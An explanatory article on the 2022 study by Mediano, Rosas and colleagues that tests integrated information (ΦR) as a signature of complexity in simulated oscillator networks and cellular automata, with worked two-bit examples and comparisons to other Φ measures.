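# Integrated information as a measure of complexity: the 2022 study by Mediano, Rosas and colleagues

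## What integrated information is and how the study measures it

Integrated information is information that a system carries as a whole, beyond what its parts carry separately. The idea comes from integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of integrated cause-effect structure in a physical system. In *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2022), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues asked whether the theory's mathematics is useful to people who study complex systems for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

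Researchers who study complexity tend to work in one of two traditions. Some study continuous systems, such as networks of oscillators, and look for phase transitions and shifting patterns of synchrony. Others study discrete systems, such as cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a fixed rule), and look for computation. Each tradition has its own measures, but Mediano and his co-authors concluded that a single quantity could identify complex behaviour in both. Their main measure, ΦR, peaked where simulated oscillators drifted in and out of synchrony, and it was higher in automata with complex behaviour than in simple ones.

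### Origins in brain complexity

IIT grew out of work on the organisation of the brain. In *A measure for brain complexity*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) observed that local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates specialise, yet the brain acts as one during perception and behaviour. They proposed a quantity called neural complexity, which measures how far groups of elements depart from statistical independence as the groups get larger. It is low when the elements are all independent or all completely dependent on one another, and high when small groups are nearly independent but large ones are not. This combination is now usually called dynamical complexity. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) describe it as the coexistence of differentiation (subsets behave distinctly) and integration (the system as a whole is coherent).

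Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, found the same two properties in experience. A person can have a vast number of different experiences, and each one is unified. Tononi proposed that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, which he measured with a quantity called Φ. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, extended the measure to systems that change over time. They illustrate integration with a digital camera. A sensor with a million on-off photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which amounts to a million bits of information. But the photodiodes do not interact, and the camera would perform just as well if the chip were cut into a million pieces, so none of that information is integrated.

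Mediano and colleagues return to this version of the theory in their 2022 study. In their view, later versions put more weight on consciousness, depart from standard information theory and need convoluted algorithms that work only for small discrete systems. (The current version, IIT 4.0, starts from a system's cause-effect power over itself, as *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* sets out.) They call their own approach "pragmatic" IIT and set aside the claims about consciousness. Balduzzi and Tononi had already remarked that integrated information might help to characterise computational systems, whatever its relevance to consciousness. Pedro Mediano had also argued for this use in his doctoral thesis, *Integrated information theory in complex neural systems*, which applied IIT to oscillators and cellular automata.

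The formula in the 2022 study differs slightly from the 2008 one. Balduzzi and Tononi force a system into every possible state with equal probability, then calculate how much its present state reveals about its previous one. Barrett and Seth instead use the states the system actually visits, which makes the measure far easier to apply to recorded data. They point out that their measure is therefore about what a system does, whereas the 2008 measure is partly about what it could do. Measures based on the states a system actually visits are called empirical Φ measures, and the 2022 study uses only these.

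### Mutual information and the weakest cut

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. A fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty. If a second coin always lands the same way as the first, seeing the first tells you how the second landed, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If the coins are independent, it is 0, the lowest value it can take. The two variables can also be the past and future states of a single system, in which case mutual information measures how well the past predicts the future.

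Now cut a system X into two parts, A and B. The quantity φ for that cut is

φ = I(X past; X future) − [I(A past; A future) + I(B past; B future)]

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is how well the whole predicts itself, and the bracket is how well the parts predict themselves, each on its own. "Past" and "future" are states some fixed number of time steps apart, and the researcher chooses the number. Because of its form the measure has the name whole-minus-sum Φ. It is one of several empirical measures; Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six.

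A system with more than two elements can be cut in many ways, and the integrated information measured depends on the cut. Balduzzi and Tononi give the example of two separate pairs, where the elements within each pair copy each other and nothing passes between the pairs. Cutting through both pairs gives 4 bits, while cutting between them gives 0, which is the right answer because the pairs are two systems. The solution is to use the cut that disrupts the system least, called the "weakest link".

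Mediano and colleagues compute φ for every way of splitting the system in two, which for eight elements means 127 cuts. They divide each φ by the entropy (the uncertainty, in bits) of whichever part has less of it, then choose the cut with the lowest quotient. The reported Φ is the φ for that cut before dividing by entropy.

The division keeps the search from settling on lopsided cuts. Splitting off a single element usually loses little information simply because, as Barrett and Seth explain, a part containing all the other elements predicts almost as much as the whole does. Suppose that splitting off one element with an entropy of 1 bit loses 0.3 bits, while splitting the system into halves with an entropy of 4 bits each loses 0.8 bits. Dividing each loss by the entropy gives 0.3 and 0.2, so the search selects the halves and Φ is 0.8 bits, even though the other cut loses only 0.3 bits. Mediano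 and his co-authors describe Φ as the minimum loss from treating a system as two separate ones, but this is true only after the losses are weighted.

### Negative values and the corrected measure

φ can be negative, even though mutual information cannot. Suppose that A and B both hold the same bit and keep it. The whole has 1 bit of information about its future, and A and B each have 1 bit about their own. Subtracting the information in both parts removes the same bit twice, so φ = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

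Redundancy is information that each of several parts holds alone, and synergy is information that only the parts together hold. Whether two tossed coins match is an example of synergy, because one coin alone gives no hint of the answer but both together determine it.

Negative values also occur in less contrived systems. In *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2025), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues modelled two continuous variables. Each variable's next value was 0.4 times the sum of both current values, plus random noise. As the noise in the two variables became more correlated, redundancy rose, synergy fell and φ dropped below zero. Other researchers had rejected whole-minus-sum Φ because it can be negative, and it is hard to say what a "negatively integrated" system would be.

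The explanation rests on integrated information decomposition (ΦID), a framework that Mediano, Rosas and colleagues first proposed in *Beyond integrated information* (2019). An older method sorts the information that two sources give about one target into four kinds: redundant, unique to the first source, unique to the second, and synergistic. ΦID applies these four categories to both the past and the future, which makes 16 combinations for a system of two parts. For example, a bit that moves from part A to part B is unique to A in the past and unique to B in the future.

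The predictive information of the whole contains all 16 kinds once. The information A carries about its own future contains four of them, and B's information about its own future also contains four. Both sets include the information that is redundant in the past and still redundant in the future. Subtracting both sets from the whole to get φ cancels six kinds, but the doubly redundant kind is subtracted twice and ends up with a minus sign. The remaining nine are the two kinds of transfer between the parts and the seven kinds that involve synergy.

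The correction is to add the doubly redundant term back. The 2022 study estimates that term as the smallest mutual information between any part's past and any part's future:

φR = φ + the smallest of I(A past; A future), I(A past; B future), I(B past; A future) and I(B past; B future)

The search for the weakest cut then runs as before, with φR in place of φ, and the result is ΦR.

By this formula, φR cannot be negative for any cut. If the smallest of the four terms is A's information about its own future, adding it back cancels the subtraction for A. This leaves the whole's predictive information minus B's, which cannot be negative because a part never has more predictive information than the whole. The same argument applies if B's term is the smallest. If the smallest is one of the two crossed terms, the chain rule for mutual information also shows that φR cannot be negative.

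Taking the smallest mutual information as the redundancy is a convention. ΦID supplies 15 equations for 16 unknowns, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy, and no definition can meet all the requirements that different researchers have proposed. The 2022 study's definition, minimum mutual information, is still used in *DIPHINE* (2026), a neural-network method for estimating the 16 terms. In practice the choice may not matter much. When Mediano and colleagues computed ΦR in 2025 with this definition and with a rival one, the two sets of values had a 0.95 correlation across 1,053 datasets from biological, physical, social and artificial systems.

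Still, minimum mutual information compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. This can give the wrong answer, as an example worked from the formula shows. Two parts each hold two independent random bits. One bit in each part stays where it is, and the other two trade places. Nothing is redundant, and 2 bits cross between the parts, so φ = 4 − (1 + 1) = 2 is already correct. But each part's past shares exactly 1 bit with each part's future, so the correction adds 1 anyway, giving φR = 3.

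### Six two-bit systems

Systems of two bits, one in each part, are small enough to check by hand. They have only one possible cut, so no search over cuts is needed. In the table, the past bits come from tosses of a fair coin (a single toss for the shared bit), and all values are in bits. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Parity is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In the parity system, the future pair is random except that it has the same parity as the past pair.

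| System | Whole | Parts | φ | ΦR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits that persist | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit held in both parts | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 | 0 |
| One bit copied across, the rest random | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One future bit set by the XOR of both, the other random | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only parity preserved | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits that swap places | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 | 2 |

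The copy, XOR and parity systems and their φ values come from the 2025 paper by Mediano and colleagues. The other three rows and the ΦR column are calculated from the formulas above. The shared bit also fits a method for constructing systems in Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper. The 2021 version also gives a negative φ for this system.

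Like the camera, the system in the first row is perfectly predictable but not integrated at all. The correction makes a difference only in the second row.

The three systems that score 1 handle information in different ways. In the copy system, a bit moves from one part to the other. In the XOR system, information carried only by the two parts together is later carried by one part. In the parity system, that information stays in the pair, and either part alone looks like pure noise. ΦID puts these in three different categories, but φ and ΦR add them together, so a score of 1 could come from any of them.

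The swap scores highest, at 2 bits, although it only repeats itself every two steps. Balduzzi and Tononi's earlier formula also gives 2 bits for a pair of elements that copy each other.

Mediano and colleagues suggest two ways to read ΦR. In terms of information processing, ΦR combines the transfer of information between parts, its modification by several parts at once, and its storage in structures that span more than one variable. In the second reading, which they consider more rigorous, ΦR is the gain in prediction from knowing the full state of the system instead of the states of its parts separately. This reading is based on the fact that the higher the mutual information between two variables, the better each predicts the other.

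"Separately" here means that each part's past is used to predict only that part's own future. In the copy system, A's past is enough to predict B's next bit, and nothing else about the future is predictable, so knowing B's past as well adds nothing. The system still scores 1 because the formula counts A's prediction of B only towards the whole.

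## What the simulations of oscillators and cellular automata showed

ΦR adds together several kinds of information, so a high value does not guarantee behaviour that people would call complex. Mediano and colleagues tested the measure on simulated cellular automata and oscillator networks, for which researchers already had other ways to recognise complex behaviour.

### The oscillator model

Shanahan (2009), in *Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks*, introduced the network on which the 2022 study builds. It has 256 oscillators of a type named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. The state of each oscillator is its phase, a position on a circle, and without connections they would all go round at the same speed. Connected oscillators change one another's speed:

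dθi/dt = ω + (1/κ) Σj Kij sin(θj − θi − α)

Here θi is the phase of oscillator i, ω is its natural speed, Kij is the strength of its connection to oscillator j, κ is a constant and α is the phase lag. Without a lag, an oscillator slightly behind its neighbour speeds up and one slightly ahead slows down, so the two draw together. The pull weakens as the lag grows, disappears at a quarter of a cycle (π/2) and then turns into a push. The researchers varied β = π/2 − α, which is 0 where the pull disappears.

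The oscillators form eight communities of 32. In the 2022 version, each oscillator connects to every other member of its community with a strength of 0.6, and to each oscillator outside it with a probability of 1/8 and a strength of 0.4. Each therefore has 31 connections inside its community and about 28 outside. The model has no noise, so the wiring and the starting phases determine how it evolves.

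The synchrony of a community is 1 when all its members have the same phase and 0 when their phases are spread evenly round the circle. Shanahan found that for a narrow range of β the communities keep moving in and out of synchrony. In one run with β near 0.1, three communities were highly synchronised between times 250 and 270 while three others were not, and from time 310 to 330 a different combination was synchronised. Shanahan measures this metastability as the variance of a community's synchrony over time, averaged over all communities. The index is near zero both in a network that never synchronises and in one that always does. A network that spends equal time at every level of synchrony scores 1/12, or about 0.083. The run with β near 0.1 scored 0.054.

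A network could get a high score by repeatedly returning to the same pattern. Shanahan measures the variety of patterns with coalition entropy, which is the uncertainty about which of the 256 possible sets of communities has synchrony above 0.8 at any moment. He scales it to run from 0, if the set never changes, to 1, if all 256 are equally common. The 2022 study reports it unscaled, in bits, so the maximum there is 8.

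Both quantities are high only near the boundary between disorder and order, which resembles a phase transition in physics. Researchers call a system at such a boundary critical. Shanahan described a balance there between attracting and repelling forces, which alternately dominate each community, but could not explain why this happens in a network of identical oscillators without noise.

### Integrated information at the transition

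Mediano and colleagues ran the network 1,500 times for 5 million time steps each, with β chosen at random from the whole circle. They dropped the first 10,000 steps of each run and kept every fifth step of the rest, which left about a million observations per run. To make the calculation manageable, they reduced each community to one bit, which was 1 if its synchrony was above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The system they analysed therefore had eight elements and 127 possible cuts.

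ΦR was zero in desynchronised networks, peaked sharply at the transition and fell as the networks became fully synchronised. Coalition entropy peaked at the same point, but its peak and the peak in metastability were much broader. Many networks with varied activity therefore had little integrated information. In *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, Mediano, Farah and Shanahan (2016) had already found a narrow peak in whole-minus-sum Φ, at a β of about 0.15, in a nearly identical network. The peak therefore does not depend on the correction for redundancy.

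The low values on either side of the peak are partly a result of how the authors encoded the network. If all the communities stay below the 0.8 threshold, or all stay above it, the eight bits are constant. Constant bits carry no information, so ΦR is zero regardless of the phases. The authors report similar results for a wide range of thresholds, but any threshold that the communities don't cross at either extreme would have this effect.

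Inside the transition, the result does not depend on the encoding. Metastability is calculated for each community separately and then averaged. If eight communities with no connections between them each moved in and out of synchrony, metastability and coalition entropy could both be high, but ΦR would be zero, because no community's past would help to predict another's future.

ΦR also depends on the order of events. When Mediano, Rosas and colleagues shuffled the observations in time, ΦR fell to zero, while metastability and coalition entropy stayed the same. The shuffled record contains all the same patterns but no dynamics, so this is good evidence that ΦR captures something the two older measures do not.

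### Longer lags and noisy recordings

As the time lag between past and future grew, ΦR rose while the network's total predictive information fell. The network is easy to predict at short lags, but mostly from each community's own past. At long lags it is harder to predict, and a larger share of what can be predicted depends on the communities together.

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues conclude that redundancy dominates at short lags. High predictability and low ΦR are not enough to establish this, because independent bits that persist also produce both, with no redundancy. The 2016 paper has stronger evidence. Whole-minus-sum Φ was negative at short lags, and in the ΦID account only redundancy between the parts can make it negative.

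Predictability stays above zero even at very long lags. In 2016 Mediano and colleagues attributed this to the network being deterministic, since the exact phases at one moment determine all later ones. The rest of the network can influence any one part, so the part's present state becomes less useful for predicting its future as the lag grows, while the state of the whole network remains somewhat predictive. But this argument applies to exact phases, and the analysis uses only eight bits. In many chaotic systems, a coarse description of the present eventually becomes useless for prediction even though the system is deterministic.

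To imitate the errors in recordings of real systems, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues flipped each recorded bit with probability p and recalculated ΦR for networks near the peak. The share of ΦR that remained was roughly exp(−p/0.04). They report that 5% noise can remove 70% of ΦR. The fitted curve gives a loss of 71% at that noise level, 22% at 1% noise and 92% at 10%. The loss is large partly because one observation of past and future contains 16 bits, and with 5% noise all 16 are correct only 44% of the time. The peak stayed in place at every noise level.

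Mediano, Rosas and colleagues infer that random recording errors are very unlikely to produce a substantial ΦR, but this does not hold for every system. In the table of two-bit systems, the one whose two parts hold the same bit has a ΦR of 0. If each recorded bit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the two copies together predict the future better than either one does alone, and the formula gives a ΦR of about 0.23 bits. Independent errors can therefore raise ΦR where the parts are redundant, as well as lower it where ΦR is high.

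### Cellular automata by class

In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell is black or white, and all the cells update at once. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Stephen Wolfram sorted their behaviour into four classes.

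| Class | Typical behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Settles into a single fixed state | Rule 32 |
| II | Settles into a short repeating cycle | Rule 56 |
| III | Chaotic | Rule 75 |
| IV | Structured, with persistent moving patterns | Rule 54 |

People who study computation are most interested in class IV, because its patterns can carry information across the row and combine it when they collide. Some automata can perform universal computation, meaning they can run any program written into the starting row.

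Mediano, Rosas and colleagues simulated cellular automata on a ring of 10,000 cells with random starting colours, discarded the first 100 steps and analysed the next 600. They used the rules that Wolfram had classified, added other clear-cut ones and left out borderline cases. Average ΦR rose with each class and was far higher in classes III and IV than in classes I and II.

The difference between classes III and IV was small, which is awkward for a measure of complexity because class III automata look close to random. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues respond that the line between the two classes is blurred. It is hard to judge by eye whether patterns are coherent enough to support computation, and assigning a rule to class III or IV is considered undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every rule. But they had already excluded the borderline cases, so this can hardly be the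 whole explanation. They tentatively suggest that a capacity to integrate information is necessary but not sufficient for universal computation.

In the caption to the chart of averages, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues report that ΦR is often negative in the simpler classes, I and II. The correction for redundancy was meant to prevent negative values, and by the published formula φR cannot be negative for any cut. In 2025 Mediano and colleagues found no negative values of ΦR in two other simulations, although the uncorrected measure turned negative in both. The 2022 paper does not explain the discrepancy. The chart may show whole-minus-sum Φ instead, since the paper does not consistently distinguish the two symbols when discussing automata. In that case, some of the gap between simple and complex classes would come from subtracting redundancy twice.

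### The edge of chaos

In 1990 Christopher Langton argued that computation becomes possible at the edge of chaos, where patterns can last for a very long time before the automaton settles down. Langton's parameter is the fraction of entries in an automaton's rule table that produce a non-white cell. When the parameter is 0, every cell turns white at the first step. As it increases, the automaton eventually becomes chaotic.

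Mediano and his co-authors repeated Langton's experiment with six-colour automata. Each cell responds to itself and to the two cells on either side, so the rule table has 6^5 = 7,776 entries. They started with a table that turned everything white and gradually filled it with other colours. ΦR was highest at intermediate values of Langton's parameter, around the transition to chaos. Different automata become chaotic at different values, so in the middle of the range some had high ΦR and others low. When the researchers plotted ΦR against each automaton's distance from its own transition, the curves lined up.

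In the chaotic range, ΦR decreased but stayed above zero. The authors attribute this to the rules being deterministic and local. The current state of a block of n cells determines the next state of all but the two cells at each end, which also depend on cells outside the block. The whole block therefore determines n − 4 cells, while its two halves, taken separately, determine only n − 8 in total. Cutting the block removes certainty about four cells, however chaotic the automaton is.

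The explanation is sound, but it means part of ΦR comes from local wiring that all these automata share. The cut destroys less information in an orderly automaton than in a chaotic one, because the four cells are easier to guess without that information. The same effect, with two cells instead of four, could partly explain why class III scores nearly as high as class IV, although Mediano, Rosas and colleagues do not make that connection.

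### Maps of single patterns

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues recognise that high averages do not prove that moving patterns are responsible, since automata near the transition might have high ΦR because of some general property of their rule tables. They therefore calculated integrated information separately for each place and time step in rules 54 and 110.

These maps use local mutual information, which is log2 [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] for a particular past x and future y. If x and y each occur a quarter of the time and occur together an eighth of the time, they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, so the value is 1 bit. The value is negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance. The average over all pairs is ordinary mutual information. Mediano and colleagues put the local values into the formula for whole-minus-sum Φ, using a stretch of past states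 instead of one.

Joseph Lizier had earlier studied the same kind of pattern with separate measures of information storage and transfer. He found that storage is high in blinkers, which stay in place, and transfer is high in gliders, which move. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues reproduced both results and found that local Φ is high in blinkers, gliders and the collisions between them, even though nobody designed it to detect any of the three.

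This is the most direct evidence in the study that integrated information is related to computation. However, the local maps use uncorrected Φ, because Mediano, Rosas and colleagues had no suitable way to define redundancy for a single moment. They treat the maps as support for ΦR too, which assumes that the correction would not change the result. Varley later proposed a definition of redundancy for single moments in *Decomposing past and future* (2023), and applied it to recordings of cultured neurons. The maps also cover only two rules, both with persistent patterns, so they cannot explain why chaotic automata without such patterns also have high ΦR.

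### Memory, simpler measures and the claim to generality

The formula for ΦR compares one past state with one future state. The authors acknowledge in a note that this covers all the structure over time only if the system has no memory, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. The full set of oscillator phases meets this condition, but the eight bits do not, because two networks with the same bits can have different phases and then behave differently. The authors address this with the version of Φ that uses a longer past, but they apply it only to the local maps. In their 2025 paper, Mediano and colleagues still list memory as a problem for future work and note that it arises naturally when some variables are unobserved.

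Simpler measures also peak when these systems are complex. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues name the autocorrelation of a single cell (how closely its colour is related to its later colour) and, for the oscillators, the variance of synchrony. Autocorrelation even does better than ΦR in the chaotic range, because it falls to zero there. The researchers argue that each of these measures suits one kind of system, whereas Φ is "applicable across the board" without tailoring.

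The formula is the same for the oscillators and the cellular automata, but researchers still have to decide what to apply it to. For the oscillators, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues treated communities as the elements, synchrony as the property that matters and 0.8 as the threshold. All three choices rely on knowledge of that particular network. Mediano and colleagues also call Φ unique in working across different systems, but showing this would require a comparison with other general-purpose measures. They compared ΦR with entropy and total predictive information in the oscillators, and local Φ with storage and transfer in the automata, but did not report results for any one alternative measure in both systems.

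## Whether integrated information is a general index of complexity

A general index of complexity would have to work for any system, but oscillators and cellular automata are only two families of models. It would also have to be a single measure, but several quantities are called integrated information, and they are interchangeable only if they capture the same property.

### Six measures on the same networks

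In 2018 Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on simulated networks. Five are versions of integrated information, and the sixth, causal density, is the average flow of information from one element to another. They did not include ΦR, because it comes from ΦID, which appeared a year later.

The researchers began with the model of two noisy variables, or nodes, in which φ falls below zero as the noise becomes more correlated. As the correlation approaches 1, the nodes become copies of each other, so a good measure should approach zero. They then tested eight-node networks that follow the same kind of rule but are connected in different ways.

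| Measure | What it measures | Two nodes, as noise becomes correlated | Highest-scoring eight-node network | Peak at medium correlation between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Prediction lost by splitting the system | Falls below zero | One-way ring | No |
| Stochastic interaction (Φ̃) | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Rises without limit | Optimised network | Slight |
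| Integrated synergy (ψ) | Prediction that needs the parts together | Falls to zero | One-way ring | Yes |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Accuracy lost by decoding the past as if the parts were independent | Falls to zero | One-way ring | Yes |
| Geometric ΦG | Distance from the closest model without connections between the parts | Stays the same | One-way ring | Yes |
| Causal density | Average flow between elements | Falls to zero | Optimised network | Yes |

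No two measures agreed in every test. The formulas show why φ falls and stochastic interaction rises as the noise becomes more correlated. The pair of nodes has 0.74 bits of predictive information, however correlated the noise is, and φ is that figure minus the information each node has about its own future. With independent noise, each node has 0.31 bits, so φ is 0.12. As the correlation becomes perfect, each node's information approaches 0.74 bits, so φ approaches −0.74. Stochastic interaction is φ plus the mutual information between the two nodes at the same moment, which grows without limit as two continuous variables become identical.

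Oizumi, Amari and colleagues had already objected to both measures in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (2016). They argued that integrated information should never be negative or exceed the information in the whole system. Whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative, while stochastic interaction can exceed that limit and can be positive even when the past doesn't help predict the future. ΦR meets both requirements because the redundancy it adds back is never larger than either of the terms subtracted. In 2025 Mediano and colleagues also found that ΦR approaches zero in the two-node model, so it would have passed this test.

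The one-way ring, in which each node influences only the next, scored highest on four of the six measures. It scored above both a network that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high Φ and a small-world network, which has tight clusters and a few long connections that keep every path short. The 2018 paper reports a rank correlation of about −0.4 between small-world structure and three of the measures (ψ, Φ* and ΦG), and concludes that structurally complex networks integrate less information. But its printed rankings give only −0.2 for ψ and ΦG and almost zero for Φ*, and six networks are too few to establish a trend.

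The ring also benefited from the researchers' choice to scale every network to the same spectral radius, 0.9, which controls how slowly activity dies away. At this value, each connection has a weight of 0.9 in the ring but only 0.13 in the fully connected network. By the paper's formulas, the ring has 9.6 bits of predictive information and the fully connected network, which came last on all six measures, has 1.3. ψ and ΦG rank the six networks in the same order as total predictive information. In the preprint, Mediano and colleagues note that the ring loses its lead in whole-minus-sum Φ to the optimised networks when the spectral radius is 0.5.

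The results for random networks were more encouraging. Four of the measures were highest when the average correlation between nodes was moderate, as a measure of dynamical complexity should be. Mediano, Seth and Barrett recommended developing three of them further: ψ, Φ* and causal density. They called the behaviour of whole-minus-sum Φ erratic. The 2022 maps of gliders and blinkers use this uncorrected measure, which is a reason for caution about them.

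### What a single number leaves out

ΦID explains much of the disagreement. In 2025 Mediano and colleagues worked out how four of the measures would respond to a system that contained only one of the 16 kinds of information. Each measure responded to a different set of kinds. The researchers concluded that these measures are not approximations of one quantity, and that they would give different results even with perfect data.

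ΦR is also a mixture, and it leaves out information that a part both keeps and copies to another part. Suppose that A and B start as independent coin tosses, and at the next step both take A's value. A's initial value then completely determines B's next value. The whole has 1 bit of predictive information, A has 1 bit about its own future and B has none about its own, so φ = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0. The correction is also 0, so ΦR is 0. If A had passed its bit to B and replaced its own with a random one, ΦR would be 1.

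Single measures of storage and transfer have a similar problem, because both count copied information. Across 1,053 datasets, Mediano and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between the two measures, which fell to −0.001 when they removed the effect of copying. In recordings from 40 healthy people, the standard measure of transfer showed more information going from breathing to heartbeat than the other way. In the ΦID analysis, most of this was information that breathing and heartbeat carried only jointly. Transfer in the strict sense did not differ significantly between the two directions.

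Mediano and colleagues also tested ΦR in a simulated human brain in the 2025 paper. Each region of the model represents the average activity of many neurons, and the connections between regions are based on a map of nerve fibres from brain scans. They gradually increased the strength of all the connections. At a strength of about 2, firing rates rose sharply. Around the same point, whole-minus-sum Φ became strongly negative, while ΦR stayed positive and peaked. The model also best fits recordings from awake people around this point.

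This resembles the peak in the 2022 oscillators, but Mediano and colleagues calculated both measures for pairs of regions and averaged the results, so they did not measure integration across the whole brain at once. Another difference is that where φ is negative, a positive ΦR must come from the redundancy term, so the result depends heavily on how redundancy is defined.

Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a definition to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics. They argue that no option is right for every problem, so researchers should check whether their results hold under a different one. They repeated their own analyses with a second definition, common change in surprisal, and report that the results held. The 0.95 correlation between the two versions of ΦR is a rank correlation, so the versions put the 1,053 datasets in nearly the same order but could still give them different values.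 The analysis also treated the data as Gaussian, a case in which many definitions reduce to minimum mutual information. The agreement is therefore less reassuring for cellular automata, whose cells are either black or white.

The choice of definition affects only the numerical values. There are 16 kinds of information under any definition, so any single measure has to combine or ignore some of them. Mediano and colleagues conclude that a general theory of complex systems cannot rely on "a single, one-size-fits-all measure", although single numbers can be useful in particular contexts.

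Four of the 2025 paper's seven authors also worked on the 2022 study, whose title calls integrated information a "common signature" of complexity. The two positions are compatible if a signature is a feature that different kinds of complex system tend to share. Fever is a common sign of infection in this sense, but a doctor cannot identify an infection or judge its severity from temperature alone. The 2022 study sometimes claims more, as when it describes Φ as universally applicable. The 2025 conclusion does not support using ΦR to rank unrelated systems by complexity.

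### High scores in simple systems

Some very simple systems also have the signature. The pair of bits that swap places, for example, has the highest ΦR possible for a two-bit system.

Larger systems that only pass values round a loop behave in the same way. In the cellular automaton with rule 170, every cell copies its right-hand neighbour, so the starting pattern moves round the ring unchanged. Cutting the ring in half breaks two links. If the starting colours are random and there are at least four cells, φ is 2 bits. The correction raises it to 3 bits, even though nothing in the system is redundant. The one-way ring in the 2018 comparison is a noisy version of the same system. When split into two halves, it has a φ of 2.4 bits and a ΦR of 3.6 bits. The fully connected network's ΦR is less than half of that, because it cannot exceed the network's 1.3 bits of predictive information.

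A high ΦR is therefore not enough to show that a system is complex. The measure is more useful within a single family of models, where a researcher changes one parameter gradually and looks for a peak in ΦR. The researcher still has to examine the behaviour at the peak, as the 2022 study did with metastability and the edge of chaos.

### The theory's own Φ in cellular automata

Results for empirical Φ measures do not automatically apply to Φ as the theory defines it. Anil Seth, who worked on the 2018 comparison, made this point in a blog post, *Be careful what you measure*. Recent versions of IIT are about a system's cause-effect structure, while the empirical measures are about its dynamics.

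*The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) calculated the Φ of IIT 3.0, the version before the current one, for elementary cellular automata. Albantakis and Tononi took rings of five or six cells and worked out what follows from every possible state, including states that the automaton might never reach by itself. They then calculated how much each cell, and each combination of cells, constrains the past and future of the ring. Φ measures how much these constraints change when the ring is cut in the way that changes them least.

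Φ was zero or close to it for class I rules and low to intermediate for class II. It was highest for class III, the chaotic class, and intermediate to high for class IV. ΦR was only slightly higher for class IV than for class III, so neither measure singles out the structured patterns of class IV.

The two measures differ more on rule 170. Its Φ in IIT 3.0 is only 1, because combinations of cells have no effects beyond those of the individual cells. Albantakis and Tononi regard such rules as no more complex, in terms of their causes and effects, than those in class I. This result is more sensible than the one ΦR gives.

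Albantakis and Tononi also found that Φ was related to how long an automaton takes to settle into a repeating cycle. The rank correlation between Φ in rings of six cells and the longest settling time in rings of 14 was 0.59. It was 0.53 when they compared rings of five and 15 cells. Small rings cannot show complex behaviour for long, because a ring of five cells, for example, has only 32 possible states and must start repeating within 32 steps. Albantakis and Tononi therefore interpret Φ as an indication of what a rule could do, whether or not it does so from a particular starting state. They conclude that high Φ appears necessary but not sufficient for class III and IV behaviour. The 2022 study suggests something similar about ΦR and universal computation.

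Even the claim that integrated information is necessary for complexity applies only to isolated systems, because a network with a Φ of zero can behave in complex ways if it receives complex inputs. In the same paper, Albantakis and Tononi studied small networks of logic gates that evolved in a computer simulation to catch or avoid falling blocks. In the easiest task, seven of 50 evolutionary runs produced a perfect network with no integration, and six produced a perfect integrated one. Only integrated networks did well in the tasks that needed the most memory. The automata and oscillators in the 2022 study had no outside input, so its results don't show how ΦR relates to complexity in systems that respond to an environment.

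### Phase transitions in other models

Physicists often study phase transitions with the Ising model, a network of units that are each up or down and tend to align with each other. Aguilera and Di Paolo used a version with infinitely many units in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018). They found that a simplified measure of integrated information stayed finite for most settings but grew without limit near critical points. They had to change some of IIT's assumptions to get this result.

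Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, examined those assumptions in networks of finite size. The Φ of IIT 3.0 can be calculated exactly for only about a dozen units, but critical behaviour becomes clear only in large systems. Aguilera therefore gave all the units in a region the same connections, which makes the calculation much simpler. The paper concludes that some definitions in IIT 3.0 fail to capture the critical transition, and proposes alternatives.

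One of the assumptions that Aguilera examined is the time span. In an infinite network with a single region, the average activity m follows the equation

m(next) = tanh(J × m(now))

where J is the strength of the connections. Below J = 1 activity dies away, and above it the network settles into a state where most units point the same way. A small disturbance is multiplied by about J at each step. After ten steps, about 35% of it remains if J is 0.9, but almost all of it remains if J is 1. A measure that looks only one step ahead can easily miss this difference.

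*The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality* found a different pattern in small Ising networks, calculating Φ at different temperatures in 159 networks of five nodes. It identified the critical point by a peak in how much Φ varied, whereas in the 2022 study's oscillators ΦR itself peaked at the transition.

*Information dynamics of in silico EEG Brain Waves* (2023) adds evidence from a model of brain waves with separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In the excitatory population, integrated information peaked at a continuous phase transition and at a more gradual change with no exact critical point. At one discontinuous transition, redundancy, transfer and storage peaked in this population instead of integrated information.

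## What the results mean for Φ as a measure of consciousness

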